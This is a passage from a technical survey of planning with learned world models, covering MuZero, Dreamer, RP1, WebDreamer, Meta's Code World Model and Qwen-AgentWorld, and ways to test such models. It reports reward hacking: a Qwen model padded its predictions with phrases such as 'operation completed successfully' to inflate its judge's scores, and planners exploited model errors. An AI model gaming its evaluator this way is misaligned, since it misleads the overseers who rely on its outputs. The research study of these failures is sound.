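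These models take actions in blocks of five. In the training data for one task, pushing a T-shaped block, consecutive actions are similar, with a correlation of 0.87. The standard planner draws the five actions independently, so they largely cancel out. Their average has a fifth of the variance of a single draw, and most candidate plans jitter around the starting point. Yin and colleagues instead drew one action per block and repeated it five times.

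The new planner reduced failures from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes, using the same number of rollouts. Better search could therefore have avoided at least 55% of the original failures (at least 38% at 95% confidence). On a task that requires getting past a wall, the new planner removed 11 of DINO-WM's 13 failures, whereas replacing DINO-WM's predictor with a newer one removed two. Rankings of world models by planning success, including many of the comparisons in the previous section, are partly rankings of planners. A difference of a few percentage points between two models means little unless someone has also tried a better search.

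The same experiments measured the benefit of replanning. The standard planner failed in 179 of 600 navigation episodes with its first plan alone, but in only 33 after replanning twice. Replanning helped much less with pushing the block, perhaps because a bad push is harder to undo than a wrong turn. One model's failures fell from 23 to 19 out of 150.

### Searching a tree

The cross-entropy method scores each plan as a whole, even when hundreds of plans begin in the same way. Tree search stores the shared beginnings once and spends more effort on those that look promising. It suits problems with a limited list of possible actions, such as board games. MuZero chooses a move like this:

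1. Encode the past observations as a latent state, which becomes the root of the tree.
2. From the root, keep following the action with the highest score until the search reaches an action that it has not tried before.
3. Use the model to predict the reward and the next latent state for that action. Predict the value of the new state too, and the probability that each further action is the best one. Add the state to the tree.
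4. Go back along the path and update the average return and the visit count of every action on it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, 800 times per move in board games and 50 times in Atari games.
6. Pick an action at random, with more weight on the actions that the search visited most. Carry it out, observe the result, and search again.

The score in step 2 is, almost exactly,

$$Q(s,a) + 1.25\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

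where $Q$ is the average return so far, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $P$ is the probability from step 3. $N(s,a)$ counts the visits to this action, and $N(s)$ counts the visits to all the actions available in that state. The second term is a bonus for actions that the search has neglected.

MuZero's model is deterministic, so for the tray it would predict the average return of 7 instead of sampling a 10 or a −20. Suppose $P$ is 0.5 for both routes and every visit returns 7 for the short route and 6 for the long one, which rescale to 1 and 0. The search makes 13 of its first 14 visits to the short route, and the bonus then leads it to choose the long route on the 15th. The search never rules out the long route, so later visits could still show that it is better than it first looked.

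The value prediction in step 3 is a major advantage over PlaNet, which evaluates plans only up to the twelfth action. A ten-move chess search can take account of an endgame 50 moves away if the value network has learned to recognise winning positions.

How much search helps depends on the game. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero on Go with about 0.1 seconds of search per move. When they later allowed up to ten seconds, it kept getting stronger and matched a search that used the real rules. In Atari games, the improvement levelled off at around 100 repetitions, and MuZero also played well when it followed only its policy network. The researchers suggest that its model is less accurate for Atari. Search was still valuable during training, because the policy network learns to imitate the search's choices. On *Ms. Pac-Man*, MuZero learned an effective policy with six repetitions per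 move, fewer than the number of available actions.

### Training a policy in imagination

PlaNet throws away nearly all of its planning after every action. An agent can instead use the model to practise in advance and then act from habit, as in Sutton's Dyna. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019), in *Dream to Control*, introduced the first Dreamer agent, which learns as follows:

1. Take a latent state from recorded experience.
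2. Let the policy choose an action and the world model predict the next latent state and reward. Continue in this way for a fixed number of steps, $H$.
3. Estimate the total reward with the help of a value network, $v$, which stands in for everything after the last step: $$\sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k} + \gamma^H v(s_{t+H})$$
4. Work backwards through the model to find how a small change in each action would have changed this total, and adjust the policy to increase it.
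5. Adjust the value network so that its estimates move closer to the totals.
6. Repeat from many other recorded states.
7. Act in the real environment with the policy alone, and use the new experience to improve the world model.

(In step 3, Dreamer averages estimates for several values of $H$.) The policy chooses each action based on the current imagined state, so it can learn to turn back when the chair moves, and the value network can learn to assign the short route a value of 9.4.

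Dreamer had the same kind of world model as PlaNet but averaged 823 across 20 simulated control tasks, compared with 332 for PlaNet. Most of this difference presumably comes from how the two agents use their models. When Hafner and colleagues removed Dreamer's value network, performance depended much more on the number of imagined steps, $H$.

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4 to play *Minecraft* using only 2,541 hours of recordings of human players. Unlike DreamerV3, which learned from its own play, Dreamer 4 never interacted with the game during training. The researchers first trained a world model on the video and the players' mouse and keyboard actions. They then extended the network to predict the players' actions and the rewards for 20 tasks, such as obtaining a particular item, which gave them a policy that imitated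 the players. Finally, they froze the world model and improved the policy on imagined rollouts, with a penalty for deviating too far from the imitation policy.

The researchers tested the agent in 1,000 one-hour episodes, each in a new world and with an empty inventory. It obtained a stone pickaxe in over 90% of episodes, an iron pickaxe in 29% and a diamond in 0.7%. They also trained Gemma 3, a vision-language model, to imitate the same recordings, and it obtained an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes. VPT, an earlier OpenAI agent that had learned from about 100 times as much video, made sticks in 53% of episodes and rarely got further. The best evidence for imagination training comes from comparing Dreamer 4's policy before and after that final phase, because the data and the world model are the same. The final phase raised the success rate and shortened the time to reach each item, with the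 largest gains on later items.

The agent found only seven diamonds in 1,000 hours, even though a fixed series of prompts during the test specified which item to pursue next. The discount factor may explain why it needed the prompts. At 0.997 per step and 20 steps per second, a reward loses half its weight in under 12 seconds, but an experienced human takes about 20 minutes to find a diamond. The diamond's reward would therefore have had almost no weight at the start of an episode.

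This kind of training also needs a model that gets the game's mechanics right. A human player attempted 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, inside Dreamer 4's model and completed 14. The best earlier *Minecraft* model supported five, and it often added large structures that the player had never built.

### Learning how to plan

Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, trained a neural network to do the planning. Their system, RP1, starts with a plan in which every action is zero and rolls it out through the world model. A second network, the critic, estimates how many steps the predicted final state is from the goal. RP1 also calculates how a small change to each action would affect that estimate. The planning network takes in the plan, the estimate and these effects, and outputs a better plan. RP1 repeats this a few times, using nine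 rollouts per decision, compared with 9,000 for the cross-entropy method in the same experiments.

In one test, the planners used LeWorldModel's predictions to move a cube with a simulated robot arm. With goals 25 steps away, RP1 succeeded in 92.7% of episodes, compared with 80.0% for the cross-entropy method with the same critic. An arm that does nothing succeeds in 56% of these episodes, so the difference is larger than it looks. RP1 planned 13 times faster for one robot and 67 times faster when 50 planners shared a graphics chip. The speed-up is smaller than the thousandfold reduction in rollouts because graphics chips can compute many rollouts in parallel.

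Part of RP1's success comes from the critic. In a test with two rooms connected by a door, a goal just behind the wall can look close in the latent space even though the path to it is long. With goals 100 steps away, the cross-entropy method's success rate rose from 13.3% to 73.0% when it used the critic instead of latent distance, and RP1 reached 99.3%. On a task with a two-jointed arm, however, the critic lowered the cross-entropy method's success rate from 98.7% to 88.0%.

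RP1 needs retraining for every new world model and goal distance. It also learned to exploit an error in LeWorldModel's predictions, in which a gripper misses the cube but picks it up anyway. Sommer and Schilling didn't compare RP1 with a policy trained using the same critic, which is an important comparison because a policy needs no rollouts when it acts.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Use of the model for each decision | Rewards beyond the rollout | If the goal changes |
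|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy method (PlaNet) | 10,000 rollouts of 12 steps | Ignored | Score the rollouts differently |
| Tree search (MuZero) | 50 or 800 predicted steps | Value network | Retrain the networks |
| Policy trained in imagination (Dreamer) | None | Value network, during training | Retrain the policy inside the model |
| Learned planner (RP1) | 9 rollouts that cover 25 actions | Critic | Supply a new goal image; retrain for a different distance |

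A robot that has to catch a falling mug can't spend 16 seconds planning each action, so it needs a trained policy. A cheap robot with little onboard computing power needs one too. A policy is also a good choice when the agent will do similar tasks thousands of times, because the effort of training is then spread over all of them.

The cross-entropy method is the most convenient when goals change often. Song and colleagues used it to plan with a single predictor in several simulated environments, specifying each task only with a goal image. Their system averaged 72.1% success over five tasks, compared with 64.6% for the best system that used a separate model for each environment. The method becomes unreliable when the reward is many steps away, unless the agent has intermediate goals or a value network to estimate rewards beyond the rollout. Tree search is the natural choice when actions are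 discrete, a single mistake can be decisive, and the model is accurate enough to make deep search worthwhile.

These methods can also be combined. MuZero uses a policy network to guide its search, and Assran and colleagues suggest training a policy in imagination to give V-JEPA 2's planner a better starting point.

### The case for doing without a model

Acting well can be much easier than predicting. A robot can learn to wipe crumbs off a table without being able to predict where each crumb will go. A model-free agent also avoids model exploitation and has fewer components to build and debug.

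A model-free agent usually needs more experience than one that plans with a learned model. Hafner and colleagues compared PlaNet with published results for D4PG, a model-free agent. D4PG scored higher on five of the six tasks, but it had trained for 100,000 episodes and PlaNet for 1,000. The largest gap was on a task that involves spinning an object with a finger, where D4PG scored 985 and PlaNet 700. PlaNet's planner scored 825 on that task when it used the true simulator instead of the learned model, so even a perfect model would have left it well behind D4PG.

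Later model-based agents did better. The first Dreamer averaged 823 over 20 tasks, compared with 786 for D4PG, and used a twentieth of the experience. MuZero beat R2D2, the strongest model-free Atari agent at the time, in 42 of 57 games. Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained a version of MuZero with R2D2's model-free objective and no search. On *Ms. Pac-Man*, this version learned more slowly than the standard one and ended with a much lower score. These comparisons date from 2018 and 2019, and both kinds of agent have improved since, so the results are weak evidence about which would perform better today.

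Model-free learning is still the sensible default when trials are easy to run and the goal stays the same, as for a factory arm that repeats one movement and can train in an accurate simulator. It suits a household robot poorly, because the robot can't drop 100,000 trays to learn which route is safer, and its owner will want different things from one day to the next.

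## Using language models to predict the results of actions

Many agents act by clicking links, calling other programs or writing code. A language model usually chooses their actions, and the same model can also serve as the world model. The agent gives it a description of the current page and a possible action, and asks what would happen next. Predicting the result first is useful because some online actions, such as placing an order or deleting an account, are hard to undo.

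### Planning one click ahead

Suppose the owner of the kitchen robot asks a web agent to buy a new mug for at most £10, including delivery. The agent has found one for £8, but the page doesn't show the delivery charge. WebDreamer, a system that Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, would choose the next click like this:

1. Propose. A language model lists some sensible actions, such as clicking "Buy now" or "Add to basket", and drops any that look irrelevant.
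2. Predict. For each action, a language model writes a short description of what would change on the page. It does this several times, because the result is uncertain.
3. Score. A language model reads each description and gives it 1 if the task would be complete, 0.5 if it would be on track, and 0 if the action would be a mistake. The agent averages the scores for each action.
4. Act. The agent carries out the action with the highest average, reads the real page that follows, and starts again.

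Suppose the model makes five predictions per action. For "Add to basket", it predicts a page with the full price all five times, so the action scores 0.5. "Buy now" places the order at once, and the model predicts a total within the limit in two of the five, so it scores 0.4. The agent adds the mug to the basket. If the model had predicted an acceptable total in three of the five, "Buy now" would have scored 0.6 and the agent would have bought the mug, even though checking the price takes only one more click. The scoring scale has no extra penalty for mistakes the agent can't undo.

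The idea of using one language model both to propose actions and to predict the next state goes back to Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*. They gave the model a separate prompt for each role and ran a tree search over the predictions. On block-stacking puzzles, LLaMA-33B solved 64% of problems this way, but almost none when it wrote out its reasoning without predicting states. The search had extra help, though, including a list of the legal moves and a reward for each part of the goal that a predicted state met.

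Gu and colleagues compared WebDreamer with an agent that acts without planning and with a tree search that tries actions by clicking through the pages themselves. WebDreamer completed 23.6% of 233 tasks on copies of shopping, classified-ad and forum sites, compared with 17.6% for the agent without planning and 26.2% for the tree search. The tree search took about four times as long as WebDreamer and has to reset the site whenever it backtracks, which isn't possible on a live site. On live websites, WebDreamer completed 37 of 100 tasks, compared with 26 for the agent without planning. In a second live test, its lead was only about five tasks out of 104.

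The predictions seem to help the agent. When Gu and colleagues had the scoring model rate the actions directly, without predicting their results, the agent did only slightly better than without planning. But predicting two or three steps ahead worked less well than predicting one. The model tended to propose helpful-looking actions that weren't available on the page it had just predicted, so every plan looked promising.

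WebDreamer's code forces the agent to consult its predictions. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that could choose whether to do so. In four interactive tasks, agents could try any action in an exact copy of the environment before taking it. Most models, apart from the GPT-5 family, did worse on average with this option than without it, and some hardly ever used it. An accurate world model is therefore not enough if the agent consults it at the wrong times or misuses its predictions.

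### What to put in the prediction

A web page can contain thousands of words, and most of them stay the same after a click. *DynaWeb* (2026) therefore trains its model to describe only what changes, then has the model apply that change to the current page.

The description also has to distinguish the available actions. "A page with an order summary appears" might describe the result of clicking either "Buy now" or "Add to basket", so it wouldn't help the agent choose between them. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) proposes testing this by taking several actions from the same page and checking whether each prediction matches the page its own action produced better than it matches the pages the other actions produced.

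Some of the relevant information may not be on the page. For example, whether the mug is in stock depends on the shop's database. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) points out that the real state can be too large to fit into a prompt, so the model may have to predict without the evidence it needs.

### Meta's Code World Model

Programs are useful for teaching language models to predict the results of actions, because a computer can record exactly what each line does. *Debugging code world models* (2026) gives an example in which $x$ is 3 and the next line sets $y$ to $x + 1$. The line is the action, and the next state is the list of variables with $y = 4$ added.

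In *CWM*, Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025) trained Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter language model, on data that included recorded runs of more than 120 million Python functions, with the values of the local variables before and after each line. The team also collected three million trajectories of agents trying to fix bugs in real software projects. They kept the failed attempts because a model of the environment also has to predict what happens after a bad edit.

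The resulting model can trace a program line by line without executing it. In one example, it wrote a solution to a programming problem, predicted the solution's output on test inputs, and compared the predictions with the real output. However, the Python recordings leave out global variables and external side effects, so they don't teach the model about effects such as emailing a customer. The team describes the work as "first steps". The model's overall coding scores were good for its size, but they don't show how much the recordings contributed.

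### Qwen-AgentWorld

Alibaba's Qwen team took on a much wider range of environments. Zuo, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, trained two models, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters, to predict what an agent will see next in seven domains: command-line terminals, software engineering, web search, tools that agents call through a standard interface named MCP, websites, Android phones and desktop computers. For the last three, the models read and write text descriptions of the screen instead of images. The prediction is

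$$\hat{o}_{t+1} = f_\theta(c, o_{\le t}, a_{\le t})$$

where $c$ is a set of instructions that can include the starting state, such as which software is installed. The full history of observations and actions does the job that the latent state does in a model like Dreamer.

Zuo and colleagues gathered more than ten million trajectories from their own test machines, public logs and earlier Qwen agents. Training had three stages:

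1. In continual pre-training, the model learned to predict the text of the trajectories, along with material on subjects such as law and medicine. Responses that mostly repeated the agent's request counted for very little.
2. In supervised fine-tuning, 7,094 examples taught the model to reason in writing before it makes a prediction.
3. In reinforcement learning, the model predicted one response from each of about 92,000 trajectories. Another language model, the judge, compared the prediction with the real response and scored it for format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. For some of the data, a program also checked whether the prediction was correct.

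During the third stage, the model exploited the judge by adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its predictions, which raised its score without making them more accurate. The researchers countered this by using the program's checks and requiring an exact match wherever the real output was fully determined.

Zuo and colleagues then built a benchmark, AgentWorldBench, from 2,170 real responses to the actions of capable agents. The larger model scored 58.7 out of 100, compared with 58.3 for GPT-5.4, the best of the other models they tested. That lead is too small to mean much. The gains over the same models without this training are more informative. The larger model rose from 54.7 to 58.7 and the smaller one from 47.7 to 56.4. Some of this gain may come from learning what the judges score highly, because the benchmark uses the same five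 criteria as the training reward, but they report that separate rule-based checks support the main results. Every model did worst on search, where the top score was 37.8, probably because a model can't work out what is on a web page it has never seen in the way it can work out what a command will print.

### Training agents with it

Zuo and colleagues used the model as a simulator, which replaced the real environment while a separate agent practised. They also used prediction as a warm-up, training the agent itself to predict the environment's responses and then testing it directly. The table gives results for agents with 35 billion parameters.

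| Use | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Claw-Eval (everyday digital tasks) | 65.4 | 69.7 |
| Simulator | QwenClawBench (similar tasks) | 47.9 | 55.0 |
| Simulator, with control instructions | Tool Decathlon (using many applications) | 32.4 | 36.1 |
| Simulator, with control instructions | MCPMark (tool use) | 21.5 | 33.8 |
| Simulator, with control instructions | WideSearch (collecting facts from the web) | 34.0 | 50.3 |
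| Warm-up | WideSearch | 33.4 | 46.2 |
| Warm-up | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 33.3 | 39.6 |
| Warm-up | SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 64.5 | 67.9 |
| Warm-up | SWE-Bench Pro (harder software tasks) | 42.2 | 47.4 |
| Warm-up | Claw-Eval | 53.6 | 64.9 |
| Warm-up | QwenClawBench | 39.8 | 49.4 |
| Warm-up | BFCL v4 (calling functions) | 62.3 | 71.3 |

The simulator's quality mattered. When an ordinary Qwen model simulated the everyday tasks, the agent improved by 1.3 points on Claw-Eval and not at all on QwenClawBench.

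The control instructions mattered even more. They described the hidden state of the environment and specified how the simulator should respond at each turn, for example by returning an error or a partial result. Without them, the agent's score on Tool Decathlon fell slightly, to 31.5, and its score on MCPMark rose only to 24.6.

For search, the simulator generated fictional worlds, such as one in which 430 people had moved to Mars by 2030, so the agent couldn't answer from memory and had to search. Over the first 60 training steps, it reached 50.3 on WideSearch, compared with 45.6 for an agent trained on a live search engine. The simulator's search summaries left out answers by design, and the agent learned to open more full pages. This habit suits WideSearch, which involves filling in large tables, but could waste time in other settings.

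The agent given the warm-up was an internal version of Qwen3.5 that seems not to have had the released model's full training. The warm-up raised its Claw-Eval score to 64.9, about what the released model scores without any warm-up (65.4). It is unclear whether a fully trained agent would gain as much.

### Whether the agents improved because they predict better

Zuo and colleagues report that after the warm-up, the agent's reasoning on Terminal-Bench more often contained correct predictions of what would happen next (78.3%, up from 69.9%). In one task, a mail server kept rejecting a message. The original agent wrongly predicted that changing the delivery route would be enough, and it ran out of time. The trained agent predicted that the server would reject the recipient before checking the route, and it fixed the right setting.

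The extra training may still have helped in some other way. Che, Yan and colleagues tested that possibility in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026), using Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, on a text version of household tasks such as heating an apple. They trained one copy to predict the true next observation and a second to predict an observation from a different moment. A third received rewards at random.

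| Training | Correct predictions | Tasks completed at first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% |
| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% |
| Random rewards | 52.8% | 30.4% |

Training the model on mismatched observations made its predictions much less accurate but kept about nine-tenths of the gain in completed tasks. In one case, the model trained this way predicted that the microwave wouldn't heat the apple, tried it anyway and succeeded. Even training with random rewards kept almost three-quarters of the gain. All the trained copies of the model considered more alternatives and repeated themselves less, which probably explains most of the improvement.

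These results don't refute the Qwen team's explanation, because the model in this experiment was so weak that most of its actions failed before training, and almost any practice might have helped. But random rewards also made its predictions more accurate, so the rise from 69.9% to 78.3% is weak evidence about what caused the Qwen agent's gains. Repeating the warm-up with mismatched observations would be a much better test.

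### The dispute over text

Yann LeCun thinks language models are the wrong basis for agents. In a lecture covered by Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he argued that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcomes of their actions, and that acting without such predictions might be dangerous. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, his reasoning is that text leaves out most of what matters in the physical world. He adds the usual argument for JEPAs, that a model shouldn't try to predict every detail. His evidence is that there are still no domestic robots and no cars that can drive themselves everywhere.

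Another objection is that a model can predict each step well without having a coherent picture of the whole. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (Jiang, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxis. The model gave sensible routes between two places but did badly when it had to take a detour. AgentWorldBench could miss a fault like this because it tests one response at a time, always after a real history, and mostly along paths that capable agents chose.

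For digital environments, LeCun's claim about agents is too strong. Qwen-AgentWorld takes a situation and an action and predicts what follows, which is what LeCun asks of a world model. Agents that practised in its simulations did better in real environments. This improvement is the best evidence here, because agents would be unlikely to learn skills that work elsewhere from a simulator that was usually wrong. LeCun seems to accept part of this. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* quotes him as saying that language models can write code but are "completely useless" for real signals such as video and industrial sensor data.

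A terminal's output is already text, so describing it in words loses nothing. Describing tea spilling across a table does lose detail, so success with terminals is little evidence about whether a text predictor could handle the spill. The lack of household robots doesn't show that text is the problem either, since training data for robots is also scarce. None of these studies compares a text predictor with a latent one on the same physical task, using the same data.

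The two approaches can also be combined. Song and colleagues built LaLa-World's latent predictor from a small language model, which does not need to describe the scene in words.

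## Checking a world model before relying on it

The kitchen robot's model gave the short route behind the owner's chair a 0.9 chance of success, which made it worth 7 points against 6 for the long route, so the robot chose it. If the true chance is 0.8, the short route is worth only $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times (-20) = 4$ points, and the robot chose wrongly. Whoever approves the robot would want to find errors like this before it breaks any mugs. The easiest way to start is to test the model on recordings it wasn't trained on.

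### Errors that build up over a rollout

The usual first test is to give the model a recorded situation and action, and compare its prediction with what happened next. A model can do well on this test and still produce poor rollouts, because each step of a rollout starts from the model's own previous prediction. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets a whole 50-step rollout right with probability $0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$, and a whole 200-step rollout with probability 0.13.

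For quantities such as positions, the growth of the error depends on whether the environment magnifies small differences. Let $d$ be the largest error that the model adds in one step, and $L$ the most by which a step can multiply an existing error. Zhao and colleagues use the standard result that the error after $h$ steps is at most

$$d\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{h-1})$$

After 50 steps this is just under $10d$ if $L$ is 0.9, $50d$ if $L$ is 1, and about $1{,}160d$ if $L$ is 1.1. $L$ is below 1 for a mug sliding to a stop on a tablecloth and above 1 for one teetering on the edge of the rack. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) treats values above 1 as normal for tasks with a lot of physical contact, which include most of a kitchen robot's work.

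A steep rise in error as the rollout gets longer is a warning sign. *SmallWorlds* (2025) found this in a model called MoSim, whose error was fairly low over short rollouts but grew exponentially over longer ones. It also helps to compare the model's error with that of a forecast that nothing will move. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) did this for a reproduction of LeWorldModel on TwoRoom, a simulated task in which a dot has to get through a door between two rooms. The model's error was 9% of the static forecast's after 25 steps and 19% after 75, so its rollouts were still accurate by this measure.

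The main remedy is to train the model on its own outputs, so that it learns to predict from slightly wrong starting points. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, tested this with predictors built on several pretrained video encoders. With the most consistent encoder, a model trained on single steps reliably ranked an expert's actions above random ones up to five steps ahead. Training on five-step rollouts extended this to ten steps, and training on rollouts of up to 20 steps gave no further improvement. Another option is to predict the endpoint directly. This prevents errors from feeding into later predictions, but the endpoint gets harder to learn as it moves further away, and *Beyond Myopic World Models* says that the method relocates the difficulty.

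### From prediction error to lost reward

An assessor also needs to know how much harm a given prediction error can do. The classic answer is the simulation lemma, which measures one-step error by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the model and the real environment give to any event. If the model gives an event a probability of 0.9 and the true probability is 0.8, the gap for that event is 0.1.

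Suppose the reward function is known, each reward lies between 0 and $R$, and the model's one-step error is at most $e$ for every state and action. Then for any policy, the value that the model predicts, $\hat{V}$, and the true value, $V$, satisfy

$$|V - \hat{V}| \le \frac{\gamma\, e\, R}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The reasoning is short. No policy can be worth more than $R/(1-\gamma)$, so misplacing a share $e$ of the probability at one step changes the expected future by at most $eR/(1-\gamma)$, discounted once. The same mistake can happen again at every later step, and adding up those discounted mistakes gives the second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

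If $e = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is $0.9R$ and the highest possible value is $10R$, so the model's estimate is informative. With the same $e$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is $99R$ and the highest possible value is $100R$. If the model's estimate for a policy is then $60R$, the true value under the lemma could be anywhere from 0 to $100R$, so the estimate is almost uninformative.

Part of the problem is the proof, which keeps adding misplaced probability even after it has misplaced more than there is. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, fixed this and found the best possible bound:

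$$\frac{R}{1-\gamma} - \frac{R}{1-\gamma(1-e)}$$

Suppose the real environment gives a reward of $R$ at every step forever, but the model predicts a 1% chance per step of falling into a state with no reward and no way out. The model then underestimates the total discounted reward by $0.83R$ if the discount factor is 0.9, and by about $50R$, half the true total, if it is 0.99. These errors equal the worst-case bound for a model that is 99% right at every step, so no proof can lower that bound. An agent that picks the best policy according to its model can lose up to twice the bound, because the model may undervalue the truly best policy and overvalue the one the agent picks.

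Nobody can measure a world model's worst error over every state and action in a real kitchen, so the lemma can't certify a robot to work there. It is more useful as a warning about predicting over long horizons.

### Model exploitation

Planning makes mistakes like the robot's about the short route much more likely, though that one could have been bad luck. Suppose there are many possible short cuts, each truly worth 4, and the model's estimate of each is off by an independent random amount, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. With 10 short cuts, the highest estimate averages about 5.5, and the robot usually still takes the long route, worth 6. With 100, the highest estimate averages 6.5, and with 10,000 it averages 7.9, so the robot almost always takes a short cut worth 4. The model is as accurate as before, and the robot chooses worse only because it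 compares more routes. The same thing happens when the model predicts a person's reaction.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that performs better in the real environment. The paper proves that if the agent can vary its action probabilities freely, a model that fails to distinguish some policies must also rank at least one pair in the wrong order, unless it rates all policies the same. The proof covers environments with a finite number of states and actions.

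Many of these reversals are too small to matter, so the paper also works out how far ahead an agent can safely plan if its designer tolerates reversals up to a size $\varepsilon$. With rewards between 0 and 1, the safe horizon is

$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/e}}{2}$$

and the guarantee holds while $1/(1-\gamma)$, a rough measure of how many steps the objective counts, is no more than $H$. With $e = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the horizon is 11 steps. A model with a tenth of the error extends it only to about 33.

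Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how exploitation developed during planning. They ran the cross-entropy method on published world models and executed the current plan after every round of the search. On Wall, another task with two rooms and a door, plans made with DINO-WM succeeded 56% of the time after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking.

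A good routine test for whether a planner is exploiting errors in its world model is to count the problems that some earlier plan solved and the final plan fails. Tian and colleagues tried 13 combinations of model, task and planner. Seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. The researchers suggest that about 50 problems are enough for a first look. The test needs an environment that can be reset, so it is hard to use on forecasts of how a person will respond.

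### Unfamiliar states and actions

Average test error is a poor way to detect this, because it weights each situation by how often it occurs in the recordings. Suppose a test set contains 990 slow lifts and 10 quick ones, and the model predicts 99% of the slow lifts correctly but only half of the quick ones. Its overall accuracy is 98.5%, but when the owner is late and the planner favours quick lifts, its accuracy falls towards 50%.

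A more relevant average would be the model's error over the states and actions that the policy visits inside the model. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses this average in place of the worst-case error in a version of the simulation lemma. The average changes whenever the goal or the planner changes, so a model that passed an earlier test can fail a later one even if it hasn't been retrained.

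Test data can also have the same fault as the training data. Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to the released recordings, in which each action moved the dot twice as far in the video frames as in the stored position labels. The model learned both rates and had a normal test error. But it predicted only half the change in position that an action would actually cause, so the planner chose oversized actions.

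One defence is to forbid actions outside the range of the training data. This raised success from 39% to 52% on Wall, but lowered it from 64% to 61% on Cube, where a robot arm moves a block, and from 77% to 70% on TwoRoom. Only 3% of the actions on Cube were out of range before the restriction, and the failures there came from actions within the range, in combinations that the model mispredicted.

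Another defence is to flag plans whose predicted outcome is unlike anything in the training data. Tian and colleagues measured how far each predicted final state was from its nearest training example, and this distance separated failing plans from successful ones no better than chance. The planner had already chosen plans whose predicted outcomes resembled the goal, and the goal itself resembled states in the training data.

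### Accurate predictions that don't help the planner

Singh's model had good rollouts, but it reached only 26% of goals 100 steps away, compared with 94% of goals 25 steps away. The fault was in how the planner scored its predictions. Like V-JEPA 2's planner, it gave the best score to the predicted state closest to the goal's encoding. Singh compared this latent distance with the true distance in the rooms. The two rose together over short distances, but latent distance levelled off at about 80 units and fell slightly beyond 120, so a dot could improve its score by moving away from the goal.

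Singh kept the model unchanged and replaced the score with a small network, trained on pairs of frames from the recordings, that estimates how many steps separate two frames. Success at 100 steps rose from 26% to 98% of 50 episodes. The new score was 24% higher for two points on opposite sides of the wall than for two points equally far apart in the same room, whereas latent distance had been 4% lower for the points on opposite sides.

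The repair worked less well on the weights that LeWorldModel's developers released, raising success from 14% to 34%. That predictor is less accurate, and its imagined states differ from the real states used to train the scoring network. A simpler score, based on the position that a linear readout recovers from the encoding, raised success to 70%. Singh also reports that, across four versions of the model, worse one-step accuracy went with better long-range planning. I would not rely much on this pattern, because each version was trained only once and, of the three with an accuracy figure, the one with the middle accuracy planned worst.

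*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence for the same diagnosis, with 300 pairs of starts and goals at each distance on four tasks. In every failed TwoRoom episode the researchers inspected, the dot got stuck far from the goal, in a region whose encodings happened to score well. They built a graph by joining training observations whose encodings are among each other's 15 nearest neighbours, and scored a predicted state by the shortest path through the graph to the goal. This is like measuring the distance between two towns on opposite shores of a lake by road instead of straight across the water. With goals 75 steps away, success rose from 27% to 95%.

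They then replaced the learned predictor with the simulator itself, which makes no prediction errors. In a smaller run of 100 pairs, the planner that used latent distance did no better with perfect predictions (19% success) than with learned ones (24%). Prediction accuracy still mattered on harder tasks. On Cube, with goals 100 steps away, the planner that used the graph score succeeded 50% of the time with the learned predictor and 74% with the simulator.

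A planner can also fail because its rollouts stop too far short of the goal. Alrasheed and colleagues gave a planner the real simulator, five-step rollouts and a score based on the true positions of the robot's hand and the objects. The planner succeeded 92% of the time with targets five steps away and 41% with targets 20 steps away. Good plans often begin with a detour, such as moving the gripper around an object before grasping it, and a short rollout ends before the detour improves the score. Making the learned predictor 81 times larger improved its predictions but didn't extend the distance over which it could guide the planner.

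In *ATM*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the encodings show what an action did by training a small network to recover the action from the encodings of the frames before and after it. Across many models for Cube, the network's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.81 with planning success, compared with 0.50 for prediction error.

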